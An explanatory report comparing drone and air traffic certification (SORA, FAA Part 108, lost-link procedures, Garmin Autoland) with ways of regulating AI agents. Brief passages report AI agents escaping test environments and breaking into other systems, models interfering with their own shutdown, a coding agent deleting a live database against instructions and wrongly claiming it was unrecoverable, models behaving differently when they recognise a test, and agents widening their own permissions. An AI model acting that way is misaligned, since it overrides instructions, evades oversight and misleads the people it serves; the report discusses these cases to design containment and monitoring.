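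Epoch later tested newer models in the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A regulator who relied on the index would not have known that neither was good enough for this work.

The result that no model passed is a little less striking than it sounds. In the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks as models master them, only tasks they have not mastered will remain. There are also few tasks, and the graders work for the organisation whose jobs are in question. Each piece of failed work still failed, but "no model passed" describes only the remaining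 tasks, not the whole job.

A high average does not count as a pass in either Epoch's results or the air traffic control grades. Hawk was satisfactory in three of four skills but failed because the fourth, safety, was unsatisfactory. An agent that handles 65 percent of a high-stakes task well needs a person to find and repair the rest. The agent has not replaced anybody if that person has to redo most of the work to find the errors.

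### What a human licence takes for granted

If a later version of Hawk passed every part of the examination, that would be weaker evidence of competence than a trainee's pass. For a trainee, passing three half-hour exercises is reasonable evidence because the examiners already know a great deal about people. They can assume, without testing it, that someone who separates aircraft correctly in Medway will also understand that a pilot who sounds panicked needs attention, and that a radar screen showing forty aircraft in the same place is broken. Hawk may have no rule for either case, and its success in the exercises gives no reason to think that it does.

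The adapted examination leaves out much of what might have exposed such gaps. The researchers excluded communication, since the programs send instructions directly to the simulator, and human factors, which covers resilience after a mistake and attitude to training. They also fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. These were sensible choices for a first experiment, and Carvell and colleagues plan to work out what human factors should mean for a machine. But the adapted examination is narrower than the one trainees take, although a program needs a broader one.

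Human errors are also familiar. Controllers get tired, mishear a height or lose track of an aircraft in heavy traffic, and control rooms have procedures to catch these mistakes, such as having pilots read instructions back. A program doesn't get tired, but it may fail on a combination of wind and aircraft type that no person would find difficult, and no existing procedure is designed to catch that. Licensed controllers also differ in their weaknesses, while every copy of a program has the same ones, so all the copies may fail on the same day.

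Aviation doesn't rely on the examination alone either. The basic course comes early in a controller's training. Graduates take further courses and then handle real traffic beside an instructor who can take over. The examination determines who may proceed to the next stage, and regulators can use it the same way for a machine. A failure is strong evidence that a program is unfit, since one that doesn't keep aircraft separated in a training exercise shouldn't control real ones. A pass justifies a trial supervised by an instructor who can override every instruction.

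An examination for machines could also include tests that would be impractical with people, such as running Hawk through the same exercise 10,000 times while changing the wind, the traffic and the delay before each pilot responds. Carvell and colleagues intend to release an open set of scenarios, including some generated automatically. Open scenarios let outsiders check the results, but developers will also build their programs around them, so assessors will still need a hidden set. A language model may also recognise the examination and behave differently during it, which a decision tree like Hawk cannot do.

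The part of the examination most worth copying is the grade for ensuring safety. Experienced accountants could watch a payment agent and mark each step by asking what would happen if the agent stopped there. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details, sends the money and only then checks the change with the supplier may make every payment correctly. It would still be unsatisfactory under the air traffic controllers' standard, because if it failed after sending the money but before checking, the money could be left in a stranger's account.

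## Risk assessment: limits on where and over whom a system may operate

Besides evaluating a machine through test hours and examinations, a regulator can reduce risk by restricting where the machine operates, and can then accept weaker evidence that it is reliable. The European Union does this for drones in its middle risk category, called "specific", using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

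The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation regulators, developed SORA with help from drone companies. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5, and EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the EU's version. The operator does the assessment and the national authority reviews it. A remote crew normally stays in charge of the flight and carries out the emergency procedures, although EASA accepts that a highly automated design may make it impossible for a remote pilot to intervene.

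### One death per million flight hours

Both versions set a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots keep their own aircraft clear of others, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would endanger outsiders no more than crewed aviation does.

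SORA counts only deaths, partly because authorities hear about nearly all of them. It leaves out injuries, loss of privacy, financial loss and damage to infrastructure. It also leaves out people who have agreed to take part in the operation.

Dividing the target by the average number of people killed per crash gives the permitted crash rate. Suppose a small drone flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. A crash endangers anyone within an area of ground called the critical area. If that area is 8 square metres, a crash hits 8 × 0.001 = 0.008 people on average. If everyone it hits dies, the drone may crash at most 0.000001 / 0.008 = 0.000125 times per hour, or once in 8,000 hours.

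The allowable crash rate depends heavily on the size of the drone. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) give a critical area of 6.5 square metres for drones up to one metre across, which would allow about one crash every 6,500 hours. For drones up to three metres across, the critical area is 65 square metres, which would allow only about one crash every 65,000 hours.

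The acceptable crash rate depends just as heavily on where the drone flies. Over a forest with five people per square kilometre, the drone with the 8-square-metre critical area could crash once every 40 hours and still meet the target. By the rule of three, about 120 test hours without a crash would support that rate, compared with 24,000 for the suburb.

The target is a rate per hour, so it does not limit the total number of deaths. A thousand drones each flying three hours a day would fly about 1.1 million hours a year. If they only just met the target, they would kill about one person a year.

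### From ground and air risk to an assurance level

After describing the planned operation, operators normally look up its ground risk class in a table rather than doing this calculation themselves. A drone up to one metre across, with a top speed of 25 metres per second, is in class 2 over areas with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. It is in class 3 below 50 people, class 4 below 500 and class 5 below 5,000. The next size of drone is one class higher in each case. The class rises by one each time because each step multiplies either the number of people or the critical area by about ten. The most densely populated part of the route determines the class for the whole flight.

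The suburban drone therefore starts in class 5. Its operator can lower the class with mitigations:

- Sheltering takes off one or two classes if people are mostly indoors and the drone could not break through an ordinary building.
- Operating restrictions, such as flying when few people are about, take off one or two.
- Watching the ground during the flight and avoiding people takes off one.
- Softening the impact, for example with a parachute, takes off one or two.

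Lowering the class by one corresponds to cutting the risk by about 90 percent. If sheltering protects nine in ten people, the suburban drone drops to class 4, and its permitted crash rate rises from once in 8,000 hours to once in 800. Operations that remain above class 7 are outside SORA and belong in the certified category.

The operator then assesses the air risk, which has four classes based on how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. Class a covers airspace where meetings are extremely rare, such as reserved airspace or parts of Alaska and northern Sweden, and class d covers the busiest airspace. An operator can lower the class by avoiding busy times and places. The drone then needs detect-and-avoid equipment good enough for the remaining risk, unless the remote pilot or an observer can watch for other aircraft directly. In class b below 500 feet, JARUS expects most drones to avoid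 other aircraft by descending quickly.

The ground and air risk classes determine the operation's SAIL, the six-step scale of assurance levels. Ground class 2 or below requires SAIL I, class 3 requires SAIL II, and so on up to SAIL VI for class 7. Air classes a, b, c and d require SAIL I, II, IV and VI respectively. The higher of the two levels applies. The suburban drone, in ground class 4, needs SAIL III if the air risk is class b but SAIL IV if it is class c. If its operator can show that crewed aircraft rarely fly there, the required level drops without any change to the drone.

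### What evidence each level requires

*AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a proposal on containment rules, gives the loss-of-control rate assumed at each level in this table. The other columns come from EASA. The test hours follow the rule of three and apply when an operator relies on the designer's flight tests as evidence.

| SAIL | Loss of control, less than once in | Test hours without a failure | Evidence about the design in the EU |
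|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 hours | 30 | The designer's statement may be enough |
| II | 100 hours | 300 | The designer's statement may be enough |
| III | 1,000 hours | 3,000 | The designer's statement may be enough |
| IV | 10,000 hours | Not feasible | EASA verifies the design |
| V | 100,000 hours | Not feasible | Type certificate |
| VI | 1 million hours | Not feasible | Type certificate |

At SAIL III, the suburban drone should lose control less than once in 1,000 hours, within its permitted rate of once in 800. But the classes are broad. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, the top of the same population band, a SAIL III drone with a critical area of 6.5 square metres would kill about three people per million hours, three times the target. That may overstate the real risk, because the operator has to assume that the whole flight is over an area as crowded as the most crowded part of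 the route.

Operators also have to meet up to 17 safety objectives covering the design, maintenance, crew, procedures and weather. The assessor rates the measure for each objective on how well it reduces risk and how good the evidence for it is, and the lower rating counts. A parachute that works very well therefore still gets a low rating if the evidence for it is poor. Applicants only have to declare that they meet an objective at the lowest level of evidence, while at the highest the authority or a body it designates checks that they do.

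At SAIL I, the operator does not have to demonstrate nine of the 17 objectives and needs only a low rating on the other eight, while SAIL VI requires a high rating on all 17. Some requirements tighten sooner than others. Operating procedures need a high rating from SAIL III, but essential parts don't have to be designed to an airworthiness standard until SAIL IV, so the lower levels rely more on the operator's staff than on the machine.

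This is a problem for flights in which nobody can intervene. Three of the eight objectives at SAIL I concern the remote crew's training, teamwork and fitness for duty. Without a crew, the authority would need other evidence that the drone can do the crew's job, and SAIL I requires very little evidence about the drone.

It is also hard to know how well the scale works. JARUS links each SAIL to a maximum loss-of-control rate but describes the scale as "not quantitative". The objectives come from expert experience and are sensible, but nobody can calculate from a training certificate and a maintenance plan that a drone will lose control less than once in 1,000 hours. Flight records could test the assumed rates if operators reported every loss of control, including the harmless ones.

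EASA lets operators use such records to widen their approval. For example, an operator approved at SAIL II for areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre could fly 3,000 hours without a loss of control and then move up to SAIL III and areas with up to 5,000. The drone and the other operating conditions would have to stay the same, and the operator would have to show either that the busier areas bring no new hazards or that it has dealt with any they do bring.

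### Protecting the neighbouring area

Restricting a drone to sparsely populated areas protects people only if the drone stays there. Under SORA, the drone normally flies in an inner zone surrounded by a contingency zone. If it strays into the contingency zone, the crew must bring it back or land it safely. If it leaves that zone too, the flight must end at once, and the drone should come down within a buffer on the ground. In the simplest case, the buffer is as wide as the drone's maximum flying height, so a drone that flies up to 100 metres high needs a 100-metre buffer.

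The neighbouring area, which a runaway drone might reach, lies beyond the buffer. It extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. At 25 metres per second, the suburban drone would cover 4.5 kilometres, so the minimum applies. Operators use the average population density here because they assume a runaway drone could head in any direction. They must also account for large outdoor gatherings within one kilometre.

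The less evidence there is that a drone will stay under control, the stronger its containment has to be. A small SAIL II drone needs medium containment near a gathering of 40,000 to 400,000 people, while a SAIL III drone in the same place needs only low containment. Medium containment means that no single failure may carry the drone beyond the buffer, which designers can achieve with a tether or an independent system that ends the flight. High containment also limits departures from the approved zone to fewer than one per 10,000 hours, and EASA has to verify the containment whatever the SAIL.

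JARUS tells authorities to watch for operators who draw an approved zone larger than they need in order to lower the average for the neighbouring area.

### What population density misses

When the FAA wrote its criteria for durability and reliability testing, it dropped population density because the number of residents can differ greatly from the number of people under a drone's route. SORA keeps density as the starting point and lets operators correct for this difference with mitigations. That seems a reasonable compromise, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on the population density map.

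For flights up to 500 feet, JARUS suggests maps with squares about 200 metres on a side. If the only building in a square kilometre is a block of flats with 300 residents, the density is 300 people per square kilometre. On the finer map, the square containing the building has a density of 7,500, which raises the ground risk class by two. The consultancy Egis calls this artificial inflation, a problem that the drone operator FlyingBasket identified. The complaint is fair for a drone that flies over the building in a few seconds, but the higher figure is right if the drone hovers there all afternoon.

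A flight's risk rating also depends on which version of the risk model is used. Del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025), in *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, found that the newer version generally gives higher ground risk classes. In one example, the same flight of a small drone within sight over a city went from SAIL III under the old version to SAIL IV under the new one. In the EU, this means that EASA verifies the design instead of the designer's statement being relied on. All three worked for drone companies and helped to write SORA 2.5. They wanted the old version to remain available for a few years.

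### The US proposal for flights out of sight

Most commercial drones in the United States must stay within sight of their pilot or an observer. Operators who want to fly farther need an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules called Part 108 to make such flights routine for drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying no higher than 400 feet.

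The proposal has two levels of operational approval. A permit would cover smaller fleets doing lower-risk work. A delivery company with a permit, for instance, could have up to 100 active drones of no more than 55 pounds each. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight and a formal system for managing safety. The proposal also sorts areas into five categories by population density and sets stricter conditions for denser areas, although the FAA had earlier dropped density as the basis for test hours.

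The manufacturer would not need a type certificate if it tested the drone against industry standards accepted by the FAA and declared that it complied. EU authorities may accept a similar statement from the designer up to SAIL III. In both systems, a mistaken declaration could go unnoticed until the authority asked for the evidence or something went wrong.

The proposal would also make the company, rather than a licensed pilot, responsible for the flight. The company would appoint a supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators would monitor the drones and step in if necessary. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot's licence.

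The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule (DroneXL, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 10 July. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. When the review began, Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the text was not yet public, so the final version may differ from the proposal.

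### Who gives way

The most contested provision, according to DroneXL, would change who has the right of way. Small drones currently must yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. The exceptions, according to Ryan, are aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, airspace around busier airports, and the most densely populated areas.

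Pilots' groups, including ALPA and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, object that pilots cannot give way to something they cannot see. An aeroplane flying at 100 knots covers 500 metres in about ten seconds, and a drone one metre across is hard to spot at that distance. In 1991 tests by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, pilots who were given no warning spotted only 56 percent of other aircraft, all of them much larger than a delivery drone. Crop-spraying aircraft and helicopters would be at particular risk of collision because they often work at the heights where the drones would fly.

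Drone companies reply that few crewed aircraft fly that low away from airports. They also argue that putting a broadcasting device in each of those aircraft is cheaper than putting radar or cameras on every drone, and that the weight of radar or cameras would make many small drones impractical.

The pilots have the better safety argument. If an aircraft isn't broadcasting and the drone has no other way to detect it, the rule would make the pilot responsible for avoiding a drone they probably won't see. The industry's point about cost is a good reason to require broadcasting devices at low altitude, but until aircraft have them, changing the right of way does not prevent collisions. In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comment on both questions. Ryan adds that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning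 for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

### An approved area for an AI agent

An AI agent's permissions are the equivalent of an approved area. A company can limit which tools the agent uses, which records it reads, whom it pays and how much it spends. A regulator could accept less evidence about an agent with narrow permissions, just as SORA requires less evidence for a drone flying over a forest.

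For a payment agent, the best substitute for people per square kilometre is probably the amount it could lose before anyone noticed. Suppose the agent can spend $2,000 a day and an accountant checks its payments once a week. A fault that began just after a check could cost $14,000. If the company accepts an average loss of $14 a day, it can tolerate one such fault every 1,000 days. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 days without such a fault to support that rate. A cap of $200 a day would reduce the maximum loss between checks to $1,400 and the days needed to 300. More frequent checks would also help, provided the accountant could recognise a false invoice.

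This measure works only for money. For an agent that renews prescriptions, exposure depends on the number of patients and how dangerous the drugs are. For one that reads personnel files, exposure depends on how many people's records the agent can open and how sensitive those records are. SORA avoids the problem of comparing different harms by counting only deaths. A regulator of agents could instead rate financial, health and privacy risks separately and let the highest rating determine the evidence required, as SORA does with ground and air risk.

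An agent limited by permissions may be able to increase its own exposure, whereas a drone limited by a map cannot change how many people live below it. The agent might persuade an employee to raise its spending cap, find a password in a file it is allowed to read, or pass work to another agent with wider access. Software that the agent cannot alter therefore has to enforce the limits, and it has to cover indirect routes as well as direct ones.

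Gradually widening an approval also works less well for agents. A company could raise the cap after several months without a loss, much as EASA lets a drone operator move to busier areas. But a higher cap makes the agent a more attractive target for fraud, so the earlier months may provide little evidence about the attacks that follow. The company would find it hard to meet EASA's condition that the next step bring no unaddressed hazards.

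Limits for each user don't control the total risk either. If 10,000 companies used the same agent and each capped its weekly loss at $14,000, a shared fault could still cost them $140 million in a week. The proposed US permit restricts the number of drones as well as where they fly. An approval for an agent could limit the number of copies in use until the developer had more evidence.

### When agents leave the approved area

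Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had asked both companies by mid-October 2026 how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

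If that argument succeeds, the law would be weakest for models still under test. These have less evidence behind them than models already on sale, yet SORA requires the strongest containment for the machines with the least evidence. A drone test range also needs containment if people live nearby, whether or not the flight is for research.

SORA averages the population of the neighbouring area, which suits a drone that may drift in any direction but would be too lenient for agents. An agent may leave its test environment because something outside would help it finish the task, so the assessor should consider the most valuable or vulnerable system within reach, even if nearly everything else nearby is harmless. For the least proven agents, someone other than the developer should also verify the containment, as EASA does for drones at the high level.

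## Failure tests: what the system does when something breaks

A drone can fly hundreds of test hours without losing its control link, so those hours may not show how it would behave if it did. Regulators therefore make applicants cause some failures on purpose, which engineers call failure injection. Rule D&R.305 of the Wingcopter criteria in the Federal Register covers failures of the motors, the control link, satellite navigation, the control station and any flight-control part that has no backup. The applicant must cause each failure at the most critical point of a flight, while one remote pilot supervises as many aircraft as the design allows. To pass, the drone must stay under control and inside its approved area. It doesn't have to finish the delivery, so this standard is easier to meet than the standard for durability testing, which counts an emergency landing outside the recovery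 area as a failure.

Some parts cannot fail safely. An aeroplane will crash if it loses a wing spar, the main beam of the wing, so the FAA saw no value in testing that failure. Manufacturers must instead list such parts and set mandatory inspections or replacement dates for them. The FAA also left bird strikes out of the tests because the Wingcopter is small and slow and carries nobody.

ALPA raised the possibility that a drone could lose its control link and satellite navigation together, which a single radio jammer might cause. The FAA replied that neither failure is allowed to cause an unsafe loss of control or containment. But D&R.305 lists the two failures separately and does not explicitly require a test of both at once, even though a drone that has lost its link may need satellite navigation to get home.

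The criteria also don't specify how many times the applicant must repeat each failure test. One success shows only that the fallback can work. By the rule of three, 30 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails in at most about one in ten attempts. Lowering that limit to one in 100 takes 300 successes in a row.

### A lost control link, step by step

A control link often degrades before it fails. The NASA paper *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures* (Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues) compares this to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, where the voices break up before the call drops. ICAO's definition, reproduced in the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), therefore treats a link as interrupted when it is patchy, too slow or unreliable, as well as when it is gone. For the Wingcopter,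 rule D&R.120 requires the flight manual to state the poorest link with which the remote pilot can still reliably control the drone. The drone may not take off with a link worse than that.

After losing its link, the aircraft waits in case the link comes back. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal to ICAO that set the longest wait at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and at four minutes elsewhere. A cargo aircraft flying at 180 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in 30 seconds and 12 in four minutes. A shorter wait would cause more needless diversions, while a longer one would delay the warning to everyone nearby. D&R.120 requires the Wingcopter to act "automatically and immediately" once the link is lost, but the applicant defines how bad the link must be to count as lost and must justify that threshold with tests.

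In the EHang conditions that China presented to ICAO, condition H025 requires the equipment to reconnect automatically after losing a link, without endangering the flight. H020 requires duplicate links for everything except video. If the links run over commercial mobile networks, they must use different providers. Using different providers protects the aircraft from one company's outage, but not from a power cut that disables both companies' masts.

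If the wait runs out, the aircraft's transponder switches to code 7400, which signals to controllers that the link is lost. When the FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) introduced the code to American controllers, it warned that some aircraft would still send 7600, the code for radio failure. Britain added 7400 to its list of codes in the UK CAA's *CAP 493 Supplementary Instruction* (2026). The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Summary of Amendments Amendment 92 to Annex 10 Vol IV* (2026) includes the code among changes adopted from ICAO.

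When the link is lost, the aircraft usually keeps to its current route for a set time, so that controllers can clear other traffic out of its way, and then carries out its preset action. Under D&R.120, the manufacturer can choose a predetermined flight (such as a return to base), circling, landing or ending the flight at once, and the flight manual must state which. EHang's condition F065 requires a procedure for each operational situation, and H025 requires the aircraft to fly by itself and respond according to its own condition. An aircraft with a weak battery could therefore land sooner than a healthy one. If the link returns, the remote pilot and the controllers must agree on how the aircraft will rejoin its planned route.

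Controllers need to know in advance what preset action an unmanned aircraft will take if it loses its control link, because they can't give it instructions and can only move other aircraft. FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* requires the operator's authorisation to include the lost-link procedure, and controllers must have it in its simplest form. Software that chose a route after the link failed might find a shorter one, but controllers couldn't clear that route in advance.

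A lost control link is harder to handle at busy airports. Published arrival routes often end before the final approach begins, and controllers fill the gap by giving pilots headings over the radio. Under guidance published in 2023 by the standards body RTCA, an aircraft without a link should complete its last clearance and any arrival route it has joined, fly to the start of the approach named in its flight plan, and land. When Sakakeeny and colleagues wrote their study, no landing system was certified for routine uncrewed use. They assumed that cargo drones would need the most precise kind of instrument landing system. At Fort Worth Alliance, the Texas airport they studied, only one end of one runway has that system.

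ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the operating rules for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft until November 2030, according to *B.3.1.8 RPASP*, a paper from IFATCA, the world federation of air traffic controllers' associations.

### Why a lost link is not a loss of control

In its response to comments on the Wingcopter, the FAA said a link interruption is not a loss of control if the drone follows its lost-link program safely and predictably. A drone on a preset route home is still in controlled flight because its own software is flying it.

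It is sensible not to count every signal dropout as a failure, because the risk to people on the ground depends on where the drone goes, not on who is steering. Counting every dropout would also give applicants a reason to fly their tests where the signal was strong.

The FAA's view is less convincing when the risk is to people in other aircraft. ALPA wanted detect-and-avoid equipment to be compulsory. The FAA refused, saying that there are several ways to reduce the risk of collision and that the remote pilot must already be able to re-route the drone around a moving hazard. The pilot can't do that if the link is lost. A Wingcopter without avoidance equipment would continue along its preset path even if a helicopter was in the way, and the FAA's definition would still count it as under control. Operating limits, such as keeping to areas with little low-level traffic, would have to reduce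 the risk instead.

### From a second computer to a forced landing

Returning home works only if the aircraft can still fly and navigate. Designers have several other fallbacks for more serious failures.

| Fallback | What it does | Where the flight ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant controller | A second computer takes over | At the planned destination | A shared fault disables both |
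| Monitor with a trusted backup | Simple software takes over near a safety limit | Depends on the backup | Misses dangers that nobody defined |
| Automatic landing | Flies to a suitable runway and lands | At an airport | Needs an aircraft that still flies |
| Parachute | Slows the fall | Wherever the wind carries it | Little use close to the ground |
| Flight termination | Forces the aircraft down at once | Near the point of failure | Usually wrecks the aircraft and may hit someone |

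A drone that loses all lift at 20 metres hits the ground in about two seconds, possibly before its parachute can open. At greater heights, the parachute has time to open, but wind can carry the drone outside the ground buffer. If a parachute opens at 100 metres and sinks at 5 metres per second, it takes 20 seconds to land, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries it 200 metres. The simplest ground buffer under SORA is as wide as the drone's maximum height, so a drone limited to 100 metres would have a buffer of only 100 metres.

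Flight termination sacrifices the aircraft to protect people outside it, so it suits a runaway drone over fields but not an aircraft with passengers. The termination system should not depend on the autopilot, because an autopilot fault may be the reason it is needed. A sensitive trigger will bring down some healthy aircraft, but making it less sensitive may let a runaway escape. D&R.310 requires safeguards against ending a flight by accident.

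The FAA does not require functional tests of emergency recovery equipment. This matters less if a parachute landing is the preset action for a lost link, because the D&R.305 test would presumably have to include that landing. For other parachutes, the omission is defensible as long as nobody relies on them. An operator who wants credit for one, such as the lower ground risk class that SORA allows, needs evidence from other tests.

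Parachutes on crewed aircraft have a longer record. Cirrus, which makes light aircraft, credits its whole-aircraft parachute with saving 270 lives since 2002, according to The Air Current. This is the manufacturer's own count, and some pilots might have been able to land without the parachute.

### A simple monitor and a trusted backup

ASTM standard F3269 describes an arrangement called run-time assurance. A complex controller, which may include trained software, flies the aircraft in normal conditions, while a separate monitor checks a few quantities, such as height, speed and distance from the boundary. When one of them gets too close to its limit, a switch gives control to a backup that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The regulator needs strong evidence about the monitor, the switch and the backup, but can accept much weaker evidence about the complex controller.

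The system must switch to its backup early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a drone is flying towards its boundary at 25 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres to stop. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, the drone covers another 12.5 metres first, so the monitor must act at least 75 metres from the boundary. A tailwind or an error in the measured position would require a larger margin. A margin of 200 metres would be safer but would interrupt more harmless flights.

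Engineers can test the drone's monitor by replacing the controller's output with the worst possible commands, such as full speed towards the boundary, and checking that the drone stops every time. They don't have to predict why the controller might issue such a command. They also need to test bad sensor readings, because a false satellite position will affect both the monitor and the controller if they share a receiver.

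The monitor can enforce only the limits it has been given, so it would not stop a drone from delivering a parcel to the wrong garden.

### Garmin Autoland and its first emergency

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is a similar backup for a human pilot. Anyone on board can start it with a button. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it also starts automatically after erratic flying or an emergency descent if the pilot doesn't respond to a check. The software selects an airport using factors such as runway size, wind and rain, then flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

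The FAA first approved Garmin Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600 (AOPA, *Piper first with Garmin Autoland approval*). The safety case assumed that the crew could do nothing. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, described this to The Air Current as a "post-catastrophic" situation, since a flight that has lost its pilot would probably crash otherwise. The FAA and EASA therefore accepted lower reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners, which need double or triple sets of key equipment. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements were relaxed.

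A calculation with invented figures shows why this was reasonable. If pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and Autoland fails on one landing in 100, the two happen together once in 100 million hours. An aircraft that used the same system for every landing would crash on one flight in 100. The argument holds only if the system almost never takes over by mistake and causes an accident on an otherwise safe flight. A Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for routine landings "would be much tougher" to get certified.

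Despite the lower reliability requirements, Garmin still had to test the system and analyse how it could fail. It began flight tests in 2014 and made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* describes a full test for the Daher TBM 940 in which French air traffic services took part.

AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland*, written before the system was certified, explains that if the engine failed or the fuel ran out, the autopilot would keep the aircraft above its stalling speed, but the aircraft would probably come down away from an airport with its wheels up. Autoland also can't abandon a landing and try again.

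Autoland's first emergency use, on 20 December 2025, did not match the safety case. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the automatic radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. According to the FAA's description, the system should have engaged after the descent only if the pilots gave no input, and the operator did not explain why they gave none. The operator said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned.

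The pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland altogether. The tower treated the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport to other traffic. The operator called the system's design "binary (all-or-nothing)". The flight manual also did not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing, which pilots would need to know to supervise it. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX had assumed that pilots would act promptly, while Garmin's analysis of Autoland had assumed that pilots could not act at all. Both assumptions were wrong, though at Denver the automation worked well enough that the mistake did no harm. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating.

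*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, but only one emergency activation had been recorded. With one success in one attempt, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is at least 5 percent. Trust in the system therefore still depends on the tests done before approval.

### Stopping a half-finished bank transfer

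All these fallbacks need a known safe state and enough time to reach it. A monitor that triggers a fallback automatically should be much simpler than the system it monitors, or it will be just as hard to verify. An AI agent may not meet these conditions, depending on the task.

Suppose a company's agent tells a bank to pay a supplier $50,000 and loses its connection before the bank confirms. The bank may or may not have sent the money. If the agent stops, the supplier may go unpaid, and if it sends the instruction again, the company may pay twice. The standard remedy is to give each payment a unique reference, so that the bank treats a second instruction with the same reference as a repeat. After the failure, an ordinary program can look up the reference and either complete the payment or cancel it. The safe state is a ledger that shows one payment or none, with no payment left unresolved.

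Having enough time to stop is the harder condition to meet. Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds. No accountant could spot a false invoice and recall the money that quickly. The system therefore has to pause before the money moves, by committing to the payment in stages. The agent prepares the payment, a separate program checks the amount and account, the payment waits for a fixed period, and then the program releases it. Until the release, anyone with authority can cancel the payment with no loss beyond the delay. The same EU rules require banks to compare the payee's name with the account before the customer authorises a transfer, which adds another check while stopping is still safe.

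The checking program is simple enough to serve as the monitor, but it should also be able to stop the agent without the agent's cooperation. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, some AI models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task.

### Stopping halfway through a medication change

Some medication changes are dangerous to leave half finished. To switch a patient from warfarin to apixaban, both of which prevent blood clots, a doctor normally stops the warfarin, waits until a blood test shows that its effect has fallen far enough, and then starts the apixaban. If an agent cancels the warfarin and then fails, the patient will gradually lose protection against a stroke. If it orders the apixaban first and then fails, the patient may take both drugs and bleed. Going back to warfarin may also be dangerous if the doctor ordered the switch because warfarin had caused bleeding.

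The preset action must therefore depend on the stage of the change and the reason for it, much as F065 requires EHang to have a procedure for each operational situation. Before anything has changed, the agent can usually leave the old prescription in place and notify the doctor. Once the warfarin has stopped, somebody has to arrange the blood test and start the new drug on time. They may have days to act, far longer than a drone has after a motor failure, but that time helps only if a clinician receives the alert and responds.

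A simple program could check that the patient never has two active prescriptions for these drugs and never goes without one for longer than the plan allows. It could not determine whether apixaban was the right choice. The regulator would need other evidence for that, or would have to require a doctor to choose the drug.

### Undoing mistakes and handing over

Agents can work more safely if their actions are reversible. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he found that the restore function worked. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

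Gray Swan's agent that deleted another team's file would have done less damage if deleting the file had only moved it to a holding area for a week. *STRATUS* (2025), a research system whose agents repair cloud services, restores the service's earlier state if a repair makes it worse, and then the agents try again. On two sets of test problems, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents, although undoing changes was not the only difference between them. Recovering money from a fraudster is much harder than restoring a computer's earlier state, and nobody can undo a dose that a patient has swallowed.

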